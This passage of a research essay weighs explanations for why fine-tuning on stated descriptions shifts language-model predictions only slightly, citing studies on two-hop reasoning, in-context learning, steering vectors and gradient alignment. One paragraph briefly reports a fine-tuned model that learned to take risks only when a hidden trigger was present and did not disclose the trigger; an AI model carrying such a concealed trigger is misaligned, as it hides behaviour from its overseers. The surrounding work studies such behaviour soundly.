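The difference between model families is the weaker reason to doubt the Bayesian account, because they also had different pretraining data and probably different fine-tuning settings. But if the settings caused the difference, that would also count against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learns nothing from rereading a sentence they have already taken into account, whereas four passes through the data can change a model's weights more than one pass can.

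The weak effect of realized descriptions is better evidence that the models aren't ideal reasoners, but it doesn't show that models can't learn to rely on descriptions. Training improves a model's predictions of the next token, and a true description helps with that only if the model can't already predict the demonstration. In the medical data, the category alone predicts how every demonstration begins. Once a model has learned this, it gains almost nothing from a description of chatbots refusing questions about knees. Realized descriptions of countries are similarly redundant if they repeat the regional majority. The medical experiment also had few realized descriptions. Meinke and Evans added 200, apparently in total, or about eight for each demonstrated item.

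Descriptions were more useful in the alias experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where no general pattern revealed who "xyz" was, and the models learned to treat reliable and unreliable definitions differently. Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer case in small networks trained from scratch on regression problems, each presented with a description of a solution. In some training sets, 10% of the descriptions were about the wrong problem. Networks trained on these sets learned to give a description a weight of about 0.88 when they had no examples, close to the ideal 0.9, and kept this weight even when every test description was relevant. So networks can learn how much to rely on descriptions when doing so improves their predictions, but Meinke and Evans's realized descriptions may have been too redundant for their models to learn this.

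### No written steps

The model has to give a gender or the first word of a reply immediately. Meinke and Evans suggest two ways a description could affect that answer. The model might work out the description's consequences during fine-tuning, so that training on a sentence about Italian teachers directly changes what it writes after "Teacher from Italy:". Or it might store the sentence, recall it when the prompt mentions Italy, and apply it in the remaining layers of the network.

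If the effect is small because models struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, it should be smaller in tests that need more steps. Other experiments confirm that models struggle with this. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed completely to combine two invented facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents. Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when the two facts shared a document or appeared in the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports models that answered single-fact questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance at combining two facts about people left out of the training examples that combined facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) suggests this happens because a model that learns a fact from simple questions doesn't automatically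 learn to use it as the first or second step of a longer one.

This could explain why Llama-2 7B lost about three-quarters of its shift when the prompt named a capital instead of its country. To recall the statement about Italy's teachers, the model would first have to connect Rome to Italy. This explanation fits the main result less well, because a prompt that names Italy requires only one learned fact, and the answer is one of two familiar words.

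Models that answer without written reasoning can make poor use of a stated fact even when it is in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to predict the next number in a list and included a description of the average in the prompt. In one version, the description was as informative as 36 examples. Without written reasoning, none of the five models tested got even a third of the benefit an ideal predictor would. With reasoning, four of six models predicted almost as well as the ideal. Weighing a statement against examples therefore seems difficult in itself, and Meinke and Evans's models had to do it from memory.

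### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

Models often use a fact more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they have learned it by fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, and separately put all or a large part of the set in the prompt of a model without that fine-tuning.

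One dataset has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gives the description and compares the probabilities of four names.

| Method | Accuracy on reversed questions |
|---|---|
| No exposure to the documents | Near chance (25%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Near 0% |
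| All documents in the prompt | Near 100% |
| Fine-tuning with added inferences | Similarly high |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than guessing. The names of some other celebrities had come at the end of training sentences, and the fine-tuned model favored those names on every question. This resembles the competition between descriptions and demonstrations, since the model's learned tendency to produce certain outputs overrode what it had learned about the people.

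The gap was smaller in other tests. A larger dataset used invented words for 110 categories of animals and objects, with facts spread over 2,200 short articles. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. When the only fact in training about a category was its parent category, even putting the documents in the prompt helped very little. On some tests, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

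Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a language model write out inferences from the training documents and adding these to the training data. Some inferences restated or reversed a single sentence, while others connected a document with the rest of the dataset. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain on questions about short passages. Training on the passages alone gave 33.5% accuracy, and adding implications written by GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%.

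How the added text is arranged also matters. In *New News* (2025), models learned best from questions and answers that they had written themselves about a news item. Putting the news item before the questions and answers during training almost completely prevented the models from learning the news, probably because they could already predict the answers from the prefix, so training barely changed their weights. Meinke and Evans avoided this problem by making each description a separate example with an empty prompt.

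Meinke and Evans's 200 paraphrases repeat a claim without working out its consequences. Applying Lampinen and colleagues' remedy to the teacher experiment would mean adding sentences such as "A teacher picked at random in Rome is probably a woman". A finished profile of an Italian woman would not be suitable, because it would be a demonstration rather than a statement. If this explanation is right, the added inferences should shift predictions more than the same amount of paraphrased text, and the original sentences should have more effect in the prompt than in the fine-tuning data. Meinke and Evans did not report either test.

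### Modest amounts of text and training

If the shift is small because the models had too little training, more text or more passes should increase it. Training on thousands of documents about one claim has large effects, which is consistent with this explanation. Of the two 7-billion-weight Llama-2 models, the one trained for four passes on the teacher data also shifted much further than the one trained for one pass on the medical data. But the tasks differ, and only the medical experiment used a chat model, so the number of passes may not explain the difference.

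The training was light. It updated Llama-2 7B's weights about 47 times in the teacher experiment, compared with 200 to 1,000 times in Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments. Those experiments also used a learning rate 30 times as high, although the right rate depends on the model and the fine-tuning method.

More exposure to the same text isn't enough for a model to answer questions about the facts in it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained from scratch on invented biographies learned to predict the facts in them with over 99% accuracy, but answered almost no questions correctly about people held out from the question training. The same was true of a much larger model trained on each person's biography 1,350 times. Training on varied versions of the biographies improved the answers.

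Meinke and Evans had already varied the wording of their descriptions, and Llama-2 7B had memorized some of them well enough to recite them. To increase the effect, further training passes would therefore have to do more than help the model memorize the sentences.

### A constant direction in the activations

A small effect can still be consistent if each description shifts the prediction slightly in the right direction. A mechanism that explains the results, except those for years, must therefore usually get the direction right, but it needn't be strong.

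In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a simple mechanism behind this reasoning in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options in many scenarios and then described itself as risk-seeking, although the training data never labelled any option as risky.

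The researchers measured what the added matrices contributed to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The contributions nearly always lay along a single line. They then trained a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the activations in place of the matrices. It worked at least as well as LoRA on the tests of out-of-context reasoning, except in a task with a hidden trigger. The researchers suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and that fine-tuning pushes its activations towards the relevant one.

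*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a related bias in 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The change in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated web text. Removing the bias made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the bias.

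A shift that is the same for every prompt can't explain the direction-adjusted effect, because the balanced descriptions cancel it out. Likewise, a general shift towards baking could make a model mention cakes more often, but it wouldn't make the model predict 450°F instead of 350°F.

A change in activations that occurs only at certain words would fit the results better. In two of their tasks, Wang and colleagues taught the model about a codename, such as "City 12345" for a real city, and added the steering vector only at the codename's tokens. Fine-tuning on descriptions might similarly change the activations at "Italy" in one direction and those at "Norway" in the other. That would explain why the effect was weaker after "Rome". These tasks show that a change at one name can be enough, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such a change, because the researchers chose where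 to add the vector. They also trained on examples rather than stated facts.

A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts. In the task with a hidden trigger, Wang and colleagues always added the same vector at the last token, and the model still learned to take risks only when the trigger was present. It didn't pass the out-of-context test, in which it had to say whether it had such a trigger. Nobody seems to have checked whether one vector could shift predictions about two countries in opposite directions.

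### Aligned gradients

The effect on Italy may arise directly from how training changes the weights. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent, a standard approximation is:

    change in log odds ≈ η × (g_description · g_prediction)

Here *η* is the learning rate. The gradient *g_description* is the direction of weight changes that most increases the log probability of the description, and *g_prediction* is the direction that most increases the log odds of the stated answer. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is positive when the two directions partly align. A description of Italy's teachers and a prompt for an Italian teacher's profile involve some of the same weights. If their gradients align slightly for most paraphrases, the prediction will move a little toward the stated answer.

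In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a related theory that models learn from a few examples to associate facts with their implications, whether or not the link is causal. Descriptions could then affect predictions without a chain of valid reasoning. The theory is also consistent with the word-matching tests, which ruled out only the simplest kinds of association.

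Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed that their models made more use of definitions with the reliable tag because the gradients of those definitions aligned better with the gradients of their questions. After the first stage of training, they compared the gradients of definitions the model had not yet seen with those of the matching questions. The directions agreed more for the reliable tag, as predicted. The squared distance between the gradients, however, was no smaller for the reliable tag and possibly larger, perhaps because the gradients for reliable definitions were longer.

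They also tested small-batch training as a possible cause, because it tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect of the tags weakened as batches grew, which is consistent with this explanation, but the models also did worse overall with large batches. The researchers conclude that gradient alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but they don't know what produces it.

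### Selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also considered whether a model might store definitions differently depending on their tag and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on activations recorded while the model answered questions about an alias. With the usual word order, the classifier couldn't predict which tag the alias's definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

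A model that looked up the tag before deciding whether to use a definition would probably leave some trace of the tag, so not finding one is evidence against this form of retrieval. A model could still retrieve information only from where it stores reliable definitions, without representing the tag. The researchers find this plausible but can't explain why their classifier wouldn't detect whether the model had retrieved anything.

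These tests concern why models use some statements more than others. They don't show which route Meinke and Evans's models took, because the descriptions in that study had no tags. One result is relevant to the study's negative descriptions, though. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipped the first stage, the model learned the names in "is" statements better than those in "is not" statements. But "is" statements had no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in. So negation can affect how well a model recalls a statement without affecting the conclusions it draws.

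### Separating the explanations

The evidence best supports a combination of light training and the limited flexibility of fine-tuning. Both can explain a small shift in nats, and researchers have obtained much larger effects by adding text and working out its consequences. Competition explains why predictions stay close to the demonstrations, but it doesn't clearly explain why the descriptions add so little. The lack of written steps probably matters more for capitals than for countries. It remains unclear whether models had too little reason to rely on descriptions, because the realized descriptions were largely redundant.

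The most useful next experiment would put the 200 sentences about Italy in the prompt of a model trained only on the profiles, then measure the same log odds. If they shifted by 3 nats in Llama-2 7B, compared with 1.46 from fine-tuning, that would show that much of the effect is lost when the model learns the sentences through fine-tuning instead of reading them in the prompt. If the shift were no larger than 1.46 nats, the cause would more likely be how the model weighs statements against examples. Other changes to the teacher experiment could separate the remaining explanations.

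| Change | Explanation that a much larger shift would support |
|---|---|
| Remove the profiles from the described country's continent | Competition from demonstrations |
| Give each country in the profiles its own random gender ratio, and add realized descriptions that state it | Too little reason to rely on descriptions |
| Let the model reason in writing before it produces a profile | No written steps |
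| Replace half of the paraphrases with worked inferences of the same length | Inflexible fine-tuning |
| Train on more paraphrases for more passes | Too little text and training |

An experimenter could also save copies of the model throughout fine-tuning and ask each one directly about teachers in Italy. If the profiles shifted before the model could recall the description, recall couldn't be causing the shift, and a direct effect of training on the weights would be more likely. If the profiles shifted only once the model could reliably recall the description, recall would be the better explanation.
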